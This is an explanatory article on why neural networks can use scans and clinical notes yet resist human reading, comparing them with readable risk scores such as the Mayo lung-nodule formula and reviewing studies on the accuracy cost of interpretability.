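# Interpretability and unstructured data in neural networks for clinical prediction

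## Why neural networks can read scans and notes, and why people cannot read the networks

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that estimates the chance that a patient has, or will develop, a condition or outcome. Familiar examples are risk scores, short formulas that turn a few facts about a patient, such as age or blood pressure, into a number. Researchers have also trained neural networks to make these predictions since around 1990, and much larger ones since the early 2010s. A neural network is a program with hundreds to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples with known answers.

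A neural network can take a chest X-ray or a page of a doctor's notes as input, whereas a risk score needs a person to pick out the relevant facts first. A clinician can follow a risk score from input to result with a pocket calculator. A large neural network is a black-box model, meaning that its calculation is too large or too tangled for a person to follow, even if its owner publishes every weight. The network can use raw data, and is hard to follow, because it makes its own variables from that data, while a risk score uses only variables that people have already defined.

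### A risk score that a clinician can check

Most risk scores come from logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n)}}$$

The $x$ values are facts about the patient and the $\beta$ values are coefficients. Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes of past patients most likely.

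The Mayo Clinic's formula for lung nodules, small spots that turn up on chest scans and are sometimes cancer, is a good specimen. Nomenoğlu, Fındık and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency of pulmonary nodule risk scoring systems in Turkish population*, print it in full. The weighted sum is

$$-6.8272 + 0.0391 \cdot \text{age} + 0.7917 \cdot \text{smoking} + 1.3388 \cdot \text{earlier cancer} + 0.1274 \cdot \text{diameter} + 1.0407 \cdot \text{spiculation} + 0.7838 \cdot \text{upper lobe}$$

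Age is in years and diameter in millimetres. The other inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. "Earlier cancer" means cancer outside the chest, and spiculation means that the nodule has spiky edges. For a 65-year-old smoker with a smooth 12 mm nodule in an upper lobe and no earlier cancer, the sum is −1.18 and the formula gives a risk of 23.5%. If the same nodule were in a lower lobe, the sum would be −1.97 and the risk 12.3%.

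The coefficient has an exact meaning in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Rearranging the formula shows that the weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds. An upper-lobe location adds 0.7838 to this logarithm, which multiplies the odds of cancer by $e^{0.7838}$, or 2.19. This multiplier is called the odds ratio. Smoking has a coefficient of 0.7917 and an odds ratio of 2.21. An odds ratio differs from a ratio of risks, so in the example the risk went from 12.3% to 23.5%, a little less than double.

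A clinician can recompute a formula like this and catch a bad input. If someone had typed 21 mm for 12 mm, the result would have been 49%, and the diameter term would show where the extra risk came from. She can notice what the formula leaves out, such as the nodule's uptake of tracer on a PET scan. She can also check a coefficient against her own patients or a published study. Of the 351 people in Turkey whose nodules Nomenoğlu and colleagues studied, 155 of the 226 with cancer had smoked, as had 76 of the 125 without. The odds ratio is about 1.4, well below the formula's 2.2. This comparison is crude, because it adjusts for nothing, including age, and all of these patients had undergone surgery. But a person can raise this kind of doubt only about a model whose terms have names.

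The odds ratios from a logistic regression are readable, but they measure association, not causation, as *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* cautions in a discussion of drug-resistant infections. A readable formula can also be inaccurate.

### Ranking and calibration

Accuracy has two parts that are easy to confuse. One is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who don't. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *Development of a prediction rule for incomplete vaccination among children in Indonesia* explains as the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the outcome a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means the ranking is perfect.

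Suppose a model assigns cancer probabilities of 60% and 30% to two patients whose nodules turn out to be cancer, and 40%, 20% and 10% to three whose nodules turn out to be harmless. Pairing each patient who has cancer with each who does not gives six pairs. The patient with cancer has the higher probability in five of them (the exception is 30% against 40%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Halving every prediction leaves the order of the patients and the AUROC unchanged, but it makes the percentages much too low, since they now add up to 0.8 expected cancers when there were two. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and AUROC does not measure it. In a well-calibrated model, about two hundred of every thousand patients who receive a prediction near 20% have the condition. Calibration matters when a decision depends on the percentage itself, as it does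 in the guidelines for lung nodules, which set thresholds at 5% and 10%.

The Mayo formula had an AUROC of about 0.83 when its developers first tested it. Nomenoğlu and colleagues measured 0.717 in their Turkish patients, and 0.490 for nodules of 10 mm or less, which is no better than chance. The formula was also poorly calibrated. Judging from the group averages, it predicted a mean risk of about 35%, but 64% of the patients had cancer. Part of that gap must come from selection, since surgeons had already judged these nodules worth removing.

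### Data with fields and data without

Each input to the Mayo formula is structured data, meaning that it sits in a named field with a known set of possible values, as a diagnosis code or laboratory result does. Unstructured data has no named fields. Free-text notes are the standard example, and *Building a Global Research Network for Fair, Accountable, Interpretable, and Responsible AI* also counts X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and waveforms such as electrocardiograms.

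*Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* (Seinen, Kors and colleagues, 2025) compared the notes and codes in the records of 1.8 million patients of Dutch general practitioners. Software extracted medical concepts from the notes, and the researchers checked whether each concept had a close match among the same patient's codes. Only 13% did, while 42% of the coded items had a match in the notes. Visits for depression yielded nearly 12 concepts from notes for each coded item, compared with about 1.2 for diabetes. The low match rate probably overstates how much information the codes miss, since software of this kind picks up trivial mentions along with important ones. The paper also points out that the common estimate that 80% of what doctors record is only in unstructured form rests on business data. At University College London Hospitals during the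 Covid-19 pandemic, an audit found that the coded problem lists held only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses, according to *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system*.

A risk score can use a scan only after someone has turned it into fields such as nodule size and location. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk* (Long, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on that step. The Brock score, a relative of the Mayo formula, estimates the risk that a nodule found by screening is malignant. It gives a 70-year-old woman with emphysema and a family history of lung cancer a 6% risk if her nodule is an 8 mm hazy spot outside the upper lobes, and a 62% risk if it is 13 mm, partly solid, spiculated and in an upper lobe. The whole difference comes from someone's reading of the image, and readings vary. Long and colleagues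 cite work in which one reader's measurements of the same small lesion differed by as much as 20% on scans less than 15 minutes apart.

They also replaced the human reader with a commercial network that filled in the fields for diameter, texture, spiculation, location and number of nodules. (Some of the researchers work for the vendor.) Over 478 patients, the Brock score reached an AUROC of 0.76 with the radiologists' fields and 0.72 with the network's, a difference just short of statistical significance. With either reader, the formula uses nothing from the image beyond those few fields.

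### Why the formula fails on raw pixels and raw words

Feeding the image directly to logistic regression, without coding it first, would require a coefficient for every number in the image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for networks, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. Few hospitals have that many labelled scans to fit the coefficients on.

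More data would not fix the model, because each coefficient is tied to a position in the image, and signs of disease appear in different positions. If the image shifts one pixel to the left, every coefficient multiplies the brightness of different tissue. A one-pixel shift does little harm, since neighbouring pixels look alike, but patients differ in size and posture, and the same structure can easily land 20 or 30 pixels away from one scan to the next. The weighted sum also adds up each pixel's contribution separately, so it cannot represent "bright, with dark all around", which is roughly what a lung nodule looks like. Brightness alone does not distinguish a nodule from a rib, which is just as bright.

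Keeping the formula short does not help either. Short formulas are a sensible goal when the variables are named, but in medical images a few pixels, however well chosen, are no substitute for a few clinical facts. Marcinkevičs (2024) remarks in *Explore, Support, and Interact* that sparsity at the level of pixels is hardly desirable in such images.

Notes break the formula in a different way. The simplest method of turning text into variables is to count words, so that a note with "chest pain" in it gets a 1 for "chest" and a 1 for "pain". Compare two notes:

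- Chest pain, no fever.
- Fever, no chest pain.

They contain the same four words, once each. Any model that receives only the counts must give the two patients the same risk.

Negated findings are common in clinical reports, because doctors spend much of their writing on ruling things out. *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) applied a simple rule to 42,160 reports that physicians at one medical centre had dictated in a month. The rule marked a finding as absent if a phrase such as "no" or "denies" stood within a few words of it. Depending on the type of report, 39% to 83% of all findings were marked absent. "Chest pain" was marked absent in 85% of its mentions, "fracture" in 95% and "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) in 98%. Physicians who read a sample of 400 sentences agreed with 97% of the marks. So in these reports,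 a mention of "pneumothorax" was close to being evidence against one. According to *A simple algorithm for identifying negated findings and diseases in discharge summaries* (2001), most negation phrases were on search systems' lists of words too common to index, so those systems dropped the "no" before counting any words.

Counting phrases instead of single words makes "no chest pain" its own variable, but "denies any episodes of chest pain" becomes another, as does every other wording. Rules like Chapman and colleagues' cover more wordings but fail on some sentence structures. Their least accurate phrase was "not", which correctly signaled negation only 63% of the time. In "This is not the source of the infection", for example, the patient does have an infection. A finding can also fail to apply to the patient now for reasons other than negation. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond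 Negation Detection*, sort findings in notes into six groups: present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional ("dyspnea while climbing stairs") and belonging to somebody else ("family history of depression").

### What a network does with an image

Convolutional neural networks have dominated image analysis since one of them won a large object-recognition contest in 2012. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains to radiologists the steps these networks follow.

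The first layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. A filter that is three pixels wide, three pixels high and spans all three colour channels has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, plus one constant, for 28 parameters. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and the constant, and writes the result into a new grid, called the feature map.

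In a one-channel version, each row of the filter is −1, 0, 1. Over a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the result is 0. Over a patch where the left column has brightness 20 and the right column 200, the result is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. The filter therefore detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. The network then applies a nonlinear function to the result, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The same edge reversed gives −540, which becomes 0.

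The network uses the same 28 parameters at all 50,176 positions in the image, so if the nodule moves 20 pixels to the left, the filter's response moves 20 cells to the left in the feature map and is otherwise unchanged. This property is called translation equivariance. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Precision Oncology* notes that the model therefore does not need to learn a separate detector for each place where an object might appear. A layer has many filters, each with its own feature map, and 64 of them on a colour image need only 1,792 parameters.

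The network then pools the feature maps, commonly by max pooling, which divides each map into two-by-two blocks and keeps the largest number in each. This halves the width and height and makes the exact position of a response matter less. Another layer of filters then runs over the pooled maps. If there are 64 maps, a three-by-three filter in this second layer has 577 parameters, and it combines the first layer's edges into corners or textures. With each further round of filtering and pooling, each number depends on a larger patch of the image. In a network that alternates three-by-three filters with two-by-two pooling, the patch is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 18 in the third and 78 in the fifth, which is over a third of the image's width. The nonlinear step between layers makes the stacking worthwhile, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. With that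 step, a deep unit can respond to a bright area with dark all around it.

At the end many networks average each of the last feature maps into a single number. If there are 512 maps, the image is now 512 numbers, and the final step is one that the reader has already met:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 h_1 + \dots + \beta_{512} h_{512})}}$$

This is logistic regression. It differs from the Mayo formula only in that its inputs are $h_1$ to $h_{512}$ instead of smoking, spiculation and the other predictors.

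### What a network does with a note

Networks for text first split the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that training adjusts until tokens with similar uses have similar lists.

Whole phrases can have embeddings too, and the Dutch study of general practice records depended on this. In one example, a doctor had chosen the code "Fracture: hand/foot bone" and the software had found "Closed fracture of hand" in the text, but the two strings do not match. Seinen and colleagues used a language model built for biomedical terms to turn each phrase into 768 numbers, then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists. This is the cosine of the angle between the lists when they are treated as arrows in space. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. After labelling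 1,764 pairs by hand, the researchers counted a similarity of 0.65 or more as a match.

An embedding alone does not solve "no chest pain", since "pain" starts with the same numbers in every sentence. The next step, attention, changes a token's numbers according to the tokens around it. From each token's embedding the network computes three further lists of numbers, by convention the query $q$, the key $k$ and the value $v$, using weights that it has learned. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with every token's key and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

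$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key. The network then mixes the value lists in those proportions and adds the mixture to the token's own numbers. Suppose that, for the token "pain", the comparisons are 2 for "no", 1 for "chest" and 0 for "pain" itself. The shares are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so "no" has the most weight in the mixture added to "pain". The numbers also encode each token's place in the sentence, so the calculation can distinguish "Chest pain, no fever" from "Fever, no chest pain". Networks that work this way are called transformers. They repeat the step over many layers, and a final layer turns the resulting numbers into a prediction.

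Attention also works on images. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Hospitals, however, mostly have an older design, the convolutional network. *Introduction to Neural Networks*, a set of teaching notes for clinical researchers, reports that in early 2026 nearly all the radiology AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared still used convolutional networks.

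A network that can process words like "no" may still misread them. Kocaman and colleagues trained an open language model with 8 billion parameters to label findings in hospital notes by status, such as present or absent. The researchers, who also sell the software, report that it was right 96.2% of the time. GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, scored 90.1% without special training. A program that always answered "present" would score about 68%, because that is the share of findings in the dataset that are present.

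Vision-language models, which learn to match images with captions or reports, handle negation worse. In *NAST*, Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026) built pairs of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays that differed only in whether a healthy finding appeared as a negation ("No pneumonia is seen") or as a positive statement ("Aerated alveoli are seen"). All seven medical models they tested scored lower on the negated wording, likely because training captions mostly describe what is in a picture. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) found similar failures in a widely used chest X-ray model of this type. Retraining only the part that processes text improved retrieval on negated and mixed queries by nearly 15%, but slightly reduced it on plainly positive ones. These tests show that a network learns a distinction only as far as its training rewards it. However, they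 concern matching pictures to sentences, and a network trained to predict outcomes from notes sees many more negations.

### Variables that nobody defined

Training is what fills the filters and embeddings with useful numbers. It starts from arbitrary weights. The network makes a prediction for a patient whose outcome is known, and a loss function scores the error. The usual loss for a yes-or-no outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened: if a patient had cancer and the network gave 10%, the loss is 2.30, and at 90% it would have been 0.11. The procedure then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change with each weight, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it:

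$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

$L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Logistic regression can be fitted the same way. *Introduction to Neural Networks* notes that the difference is scale, since a logistic regression with ten predictors has 11 parameters and a deep network may have millions.

Training needs only the image and the outcome, so nobody has to record a tumour's diameter or the lobe it is in. Hospitals often have the outcome already, in a pathology report or a date of death. This is why networks can use data that nobody has coded. Earlier image software relied on measurements that people designed by hand, often after an expert had outlined the tumour. Yamashita and colleagues list the absence of both steps among the main differences between networks and the earlier software. But networks need far more data because they have many more parameters to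 set.

The learned variables hold real information. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, took two networks that turn any image into a list of numbers, 1,536 in one case and 1,024 in the other, and used the lists to identify anatomy on CT and MRI slices. The AUROC was about 0.91 with either. With random weights in place of the learned ones, it was between 0.61 and 0.65. The network with 1,024 numbers had learned from general images with no medical focus and without any human labels. (The scans showed normal anatomy, so the result says nothing about detecting disease.)

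A neural network learns which variables to use, and it can learn bad ones. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable link to the illness, such as a scanner mark or a note template. If using a shortcut lowers the loss, the network will learn to use it. In a risk score, a shortcut would have to appear in the formula, where somebody would probably question it.

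### Why the learned variables resist reading

Someone who opens a trained network finds 512 or 1,024 unlabeled numbers in its last layer. Wesp and colleagues write that clinicians "cannot interrogate or verify" such representations. The numbers need not correspond one for one to clinical findings, so looking at which images make each number large may not be enough to name it.

A toy case with two units shows why. Suppose fluid around the lung raises both units by 1, and an enlarged heart raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1.

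| Patient | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0 | 0 |
| Fluid around the lung | 1 | 1 |
| Enlarged heart | 1 | −1 |
| Both findings | 2 | 0 |

This is a distributed representation, in which each finding is spread over both units and each unit responds to both findings. A reading of 1 on the first unit could mean either finding alone, and a reading of 0 on the second could come from a healthy patient or one with both findings. No information is lost, because the next layer can recover the fluid finding as half the sum of the two units and the heart finding as half the difference.

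Training does little to favor one unit per finding. Any mixing of the last layer's units that the coefficients can undo gives the same predictions and therefore the same loss. A network that must distinguish more things than it has units also has to reuse units. Researchers call a unit with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. Some now train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite the mixed activity as a few active features out of thousands, in the hope that people can name those features.

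Individual weights are no easier to interpret. The 28 parameters of a first-layer filter can sometimes be understood, as with the vertical edge detector above. But a weight in the tenth layer multiplies one unnamed quantity to help produce another, so it doesn't correspond to any clinical statement that could be true or false. Networks also have no equivalent of the fixed odds ratios in the Mayo formula, where an upper-lobe location multiplies the odds by 2.19 for every patient. Each ReLU in a network passes a signal on or blocks it depending on the rest of the image, so brightening the same pixel can raise one patient's predicted risk and lower another's.

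### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

There are two broad responses to this. Marcinkevičs notes that researchers have not agreed on definitions of "interpretability" and "explainability", and adopts a distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow from input to prediction. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after training, and the model itself stays opaque. The best-known kind of explanation is a heatmap that colours the parts of an X-ray said to have driven a prediction.

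Building an interpretable model can be written as a constrained version of ordinary training:

$$\min_{f \in F_I} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, (x_i, y_i)) + C \cdot \Omega(f)$$

The first term is the average loss $\ell$ over $N$ patients, where $x_i$ is a patient's data and $y_i$ the outcome. The set $F_I$ contains only models of a form that people can follow, such as short formulas or small decision trees. The penalty $\Omega$ grows as a model gets harder to follow, for instance with each extra variable, and $C$ sets how much accuracy one will give up for simplicity. It is fairly clear what to put in $F_I$ when the data are a table of named fields, but not when they are pixels. The last layer of an image network is a logistic regression, the same form as the Mayo formula, but people cannot read it because they cannot read its inputs. Legibility therefore depends on the variables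 at least as much as on the arithmetic, and an interpretable model for images or notes needs a source of named variables.

A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually determined the output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. An interpretable model's calculation is its own explanation, so it is faithful unless somebody paraphrases it badly. An explanation produced by a separate method can have one quality without the other. *Introduction to Neural Networks* calls it only partly true that networks are uninterpretable black boxes, because heatmaps and displays of attention give clinically meaningful explanations. That may be right, but being meaningful to a clinician is a form of plausibility and does not show that an explanation is faithful.

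A network might predict pneumonia largely from a stamp that one ward's portable X-ray machine leaves in the corner of the film. Most radiologists would accept a heatmap that highlighted a cloudy patch in the lung, even though it would misrepresent what the network relied on. A heatmap that highlighted the corner would look absurd but be more useful, because it would expose the shortcut. Radiologists can judge whether a heatmap is plausible by looking at it, but checking whether it is faithful to the network requires an experiment, such as blanking out the stamp, running the image again, and seeing whether the predicted risk changes.

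## How much accuracy interpretability costs, by type of data

The cost of interpretability is the performance that someone gives up by choosing the best interpretable model over the best black-box model, for the same patients and the same outcome. In symbols:

$$\Delta = \max_{f \in F} M(f) - \max_{f \in F_I} M(f)$$

$M$ measures performance on new patients, for instance by AUROC. $F$ contains models of every kind, and $F_I$ contains only the interpretable ones. If $\Delta$ is 0.02 in AUROC, the black box correctly ranks about two more of every hundred pairs of patients.

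In theory, $\Delta$ is never negative, because every interpretable model also belongs to $F$. But measured gaps are sometimes negative, because researchers can find only the best model they could fit to a limited number of patients, and a flexible model can fit chance patterns in that sample that don't recur in new patients. A published gap therefore depends on how the researchers ran the comparison as well as on the medical problem.

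Both models need tuning, which means trying several settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and keeping the one that does best on patients not used for fitting. They also need the same inputs. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* uses TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, to predict kidney injury. One of its comparisons is with a deliberately short logistic regression on eight admission variables, which stands in for a simple clinical assessment. The comparison is reasonable, but the gap combines the accuracy lost by using a readable model with the accuracy lost by leaving out variables.

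The models should also be tested on patients from elsewhere. *DeLLiriuM* compares models that predict delirium in intensive care, including boosted decision trees, which combine hundreds of small yes-or-no trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. (CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost are common programs for this, and nobody can follow the combined result.) On patients from the health system where the models were developed, boosted trees, a plain neural network and a language model nearly tied, with AUROCs of 0.841, 0.845 and 0.848. On outside records, they scored 0.772, 0.717 and 0.825. The order can also reverse between internal and external tests. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost in the internal test (0.964 to 0.890) but lower in the external one (0.858 to 0.912), although the uncertainty ranges of the external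 results overlap.

Two quite different models can also look equal on AUROC alone. In *Prediction of Postoperative Vomiting Within 24 Hours Using Machine Learning*, logistic regression and XGBoost had preoperative AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.725, but Brier scores of 0.087 and 0.171. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Since the two models ranked patients about equally well, most of the difference must come from calibration. One likely cause is a setting that gives rare cases extra weight, which inflates the predicted risks. Rescaling the predictions can often fix this if researchers check calibration, but 56 of the 71 studies in a 2019 review didn't report it, according to *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, 2025).

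### Tables of named fields

The same 2019 review pooled 145 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning on clinical tables, all with a low risk of bias, and found no advantage in AUROC for machine learning. Hu argues that clinical tables suit regression because they tend to be small and noisy, with a handful of predictors that clinicians already know matter and whose effects are close to linear. Flexible models need more patients before their predictions become stable. In one study that Hu cites, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) could need over 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression. Even so, 73% of the regression models in a 2023 review had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

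Hu's division between machine learning and other models doesn't quite match the division between opaque and readable ones. Hu counts a logistic regression as machine learning if software tuned its penalty or picked its variables, but the resulting formula is as easy to read as any other.

For outcomes that depend on time, such as survival after a diagnosis, the standard readable formula is the Cox model, which multiplies a baseline rate by a fixed factor for each variable. In *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl (2025) compared it with a random forest for survival data and a neural network called DeepHit. They used nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop tunes each model and an outer loop tests it on patients not used for tuning. In simulated data with curved effects or interactions between variables, machine learning predicted better once there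 were at least 500 patients. On real clinical tables its gains were minimal, and in some cases a Cox model with a penalty recovered much of them. Machine learning did predict better on imaging and on data with very many variables. The researchers also combined the Cox model with a machine learning model and measured the improvement over Cox alone, to estimate what the readable formula misses.

"Usually small" still leaves room for some sizable gaps. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, ran ten models on eight prediction tasks from one Chinese hospital, and tuned the regression as well as the tree-based models. Four of the tasks came out as follows:

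| Task | Patients | Inputs | Logistic regression | Best model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of unknown cause | 310 | Heart ultrasound measurements | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.001 |
| Adenomyosis (a disease of the womb) | 1,192 | Laboratory tests | 0.887 | 0.901 | 0.014 |
| Stroke of unknown cause | 289 | Laboratory tests | 0.831 | 0.887 | 0.056 |
| Leg or other deep vein clots in intensive care | 789 | Laboratory tests | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.084 |

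The best model was CatBoost in the first row and TabPFN in the others. The two stroke rows cover the same illness and similar numbers of patients, but the gap is negligible with one set of inputs and fairly large with the other, so the disease alone does not determine it. One possible reason for the larger gap is that a laboratory value can be dangerous when it is either too high or too low, which a straight-line term cannot represent. The researchers tuned only the type and strength of the regression's penalty. If they included no curved terms, adding a few might have narrowed the gap in the last two rows while keeping the formula readable.

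The last row also shows that AUROC is a poor measure of how useful a model would be in practice. At the study's cut-off, logistic regression flagged 0.3% of the patients who had clots and TabPFN flagged 8%, so neither would have been much help on a ward without a lower cut-off. Other neural networks did far worse than logistic regression. TabNet scored 0.350 on the stroke task with laboratory tests, which is worse than guessing.

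Other recent results fall within the same range. *Integrating multiple data sources to predict all-cause readmission or mortality* tested models for patients with substance misuse on 4,057 hospital visits from a later period. With health records as input, a penalised regression scored 0.710 and XGBoost scored 0.739. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* reports a much wider gap, with regression scoring 0.728 and TabPFN 0.822 on the same ten predictors. But its sample was small, and the regression's score varied between test rounds by almost as much as the gap.

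*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent clinical test of TabPFN, compares this neural network with twelve older methods on twelve tasks, with between 788 and 139,528 patients each. TabPFN beat the best older method in two tasks and lost in ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUROC. The study's narrow uncertainty ranges leave out variation from the choice of test patients, because the researchers resampled the training patients but kept one fixed test set. The best older method was boosted trees in eleven tasks and a random forest in one, never logistic regression or the single decision tree. Since boosted trees and random forests are also black boxes, the results suggest that a hospital with tabular data can get top accuracy without a neural network, but not that a readable model would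 match it.

In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3, a newer version of TabPFN, scored higher than XGBoost on small tables for diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). It scored lower on two large intensive care databases (0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792).

Hospitals often want to know whether a readable model would improve on the one they already use, which is a simpler question than the size of $\Delta$. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) used patient data to optimise a scoring sheet that nurses fill in to judge which inpatients may fall. The optimised sheet performed worse than XGBoost but substantially better than the original, and it fitted into the existing routine.

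### What free text adds

When records include clinical notes, a readable formula may be less accurate than a neural network because it is simple, or because it cannot take the notes as input and so misses relevant facts in them. Studies that compare structured fields alone with fields plus notes mainly measure the second effect.

The information in notes can improve predictions a lot. *Enhancing cause of death prediction* trained models at two American health systems. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, adding notes to the structured data raised the AUROC, averaged over causes of death, from 0.86 to 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, where the model using only structured data was weaker, the gain was three times as large, from 0.80 to 0.92.

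*Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* shows, within one group of patients, that the accuracy lost to interpretability depends on the type of data. The task was to identify which of 3,828 emergency visits by children involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes and chief complaint | 0.865 |
| The same, plus a standard suicide risk questionnaire | 0.935 |
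| The richest set of structured fields | 0.965 |
| Notes alone, best method | 0.970 |
| Richest structured fields and notes | 0.977 |

Notes and fields together add 0.112 over the codes, and the notes add 0.012 over the richest structured fields. An abstract could report either figure as the value of free text. The 0.012 figure is fairer for a hospital that already fills in those fields, and the 0.112 figure is fairer for one that has only billing codes.

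Clinical notes sometimes contribute little to prediction. In the study of vomiting after surgery, adding features from text changed the AUROC only slightly because the structured surgical data already carried most of the signal. *Predicting Acute Cerebrovascular Events in Stroke Alerts* tested twelve combinations of note author and time of writing on 10,379 alerts. The best model using only notes reached an AUROC of 0.67, possibly because little was on file in the first minutes of a suspected stroke. Note quality may also matter. *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction* found a larger gain in the dataset with better and more complete notes, though with only two datasets, other differences could explain it.

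*From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 review, argues that the value of text depends on the question. A single score for a note's positive or negative tone adds almost nothing to a standard severity score in predicting death weeks later. In a sepsis model built on 218,715 hospital episodes, by contrast, 73% of the selected predictors came from notes, and the AUROC was 0.95. The review's conclusion that text was most of the signal goes a bit too far, since the number of predictors doesn't show how much each one contributes, and a few laboratory values could outweigh dozens of phrases. The broader point is plausible, because a note describes what the doctor sees that day, so it should help more with recognising a present illness than with forecasting a distant one.

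Two studies that seem to be strong evidence for text need careful interpretation. In the first, *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the records of 469,496 patients of English general practices. Their model combines an ordinary neural network for numbers with BERT, a 2018 transformer for text. Its AUROC was 0.744 in men and 0.782 in women, and 0.736 and 0.775 on 144,370 records from London practices held out for testing. It outscored several machine learning models and QRISK3, the formula British guidelines recommend for heart and stroke risk.

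The paper's conclusion credits the combination of structured variables and unstructured clinical text, but its method only rewrote structured fields as sentences. Patients aged 46 and 52 both became "a middle-aged adult". No doctors' notes went into the model, so the result cannot show what notes add. The inputs also included each patient's QRISK risk category, so the network could build on the readable score's result. Writing fields as words may also help because words may carry over between hospitals better than local codes do. In the delirium study, the language model that scored best on outside hospitals also read structured records as text.

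Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing diabetes risk stratification through natural language processing*, fine-tuned BERT to score free-text notes for signs of risky habits, such as a sedentary job or frequent fast food, and added that score to a logistic regression with the usual variables. In 1,879 people, adding the score raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92, and three other types of model gained about as much. If that held up, it would be a good result for readable models, because the final step is a regression with a named text variable, although a neural network produces that variable.

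There are several reasons to doubt this result. The test set had only 376 people. The data come from a public collection on the website Kaggle, whose maintainer dated the text to 2015–2019, yet the researchers split the patients into those diagnosed before and after January 2020. The structured model's inputs included blood sugar results, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, so its score of 0.83 is oddly low. One of the habits the text model was used to detect was skipping medication, which suggests that a patient had already been diagnosed. Some of the gain may therefore come from notes that already revealed the diagnosis.

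### Rudin's argument and the problem of pixels

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against accepting a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin argues that people who explain a black box after the fact could have avoided the problem by building an interpretable model. She calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off, and argues that complex models are often no more accurate, especially when the data are structured and the input variables are meaningful in themselves. When a simple model is less accurate, the modeller can examine its errors and improve the variables. This is harder with an opaque model, because the modeller can't trace its errors to particular variables.

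Most of the evidence on tables is consistent with this. *Psychological AI* adds that a widely circulated chart of the trade-off, from a research programme on explainable AI, has no numbers on its axes and appears not to rest on data. The article also cites a review of 97 forecasting studies in which complexity raised the error by 27% on average. That figure probably does not apply to images. The studies forecast things that change over time, so complex models learn patterns that soon stop being true, whereas a broken bone will look much the same on next year's X-rays.

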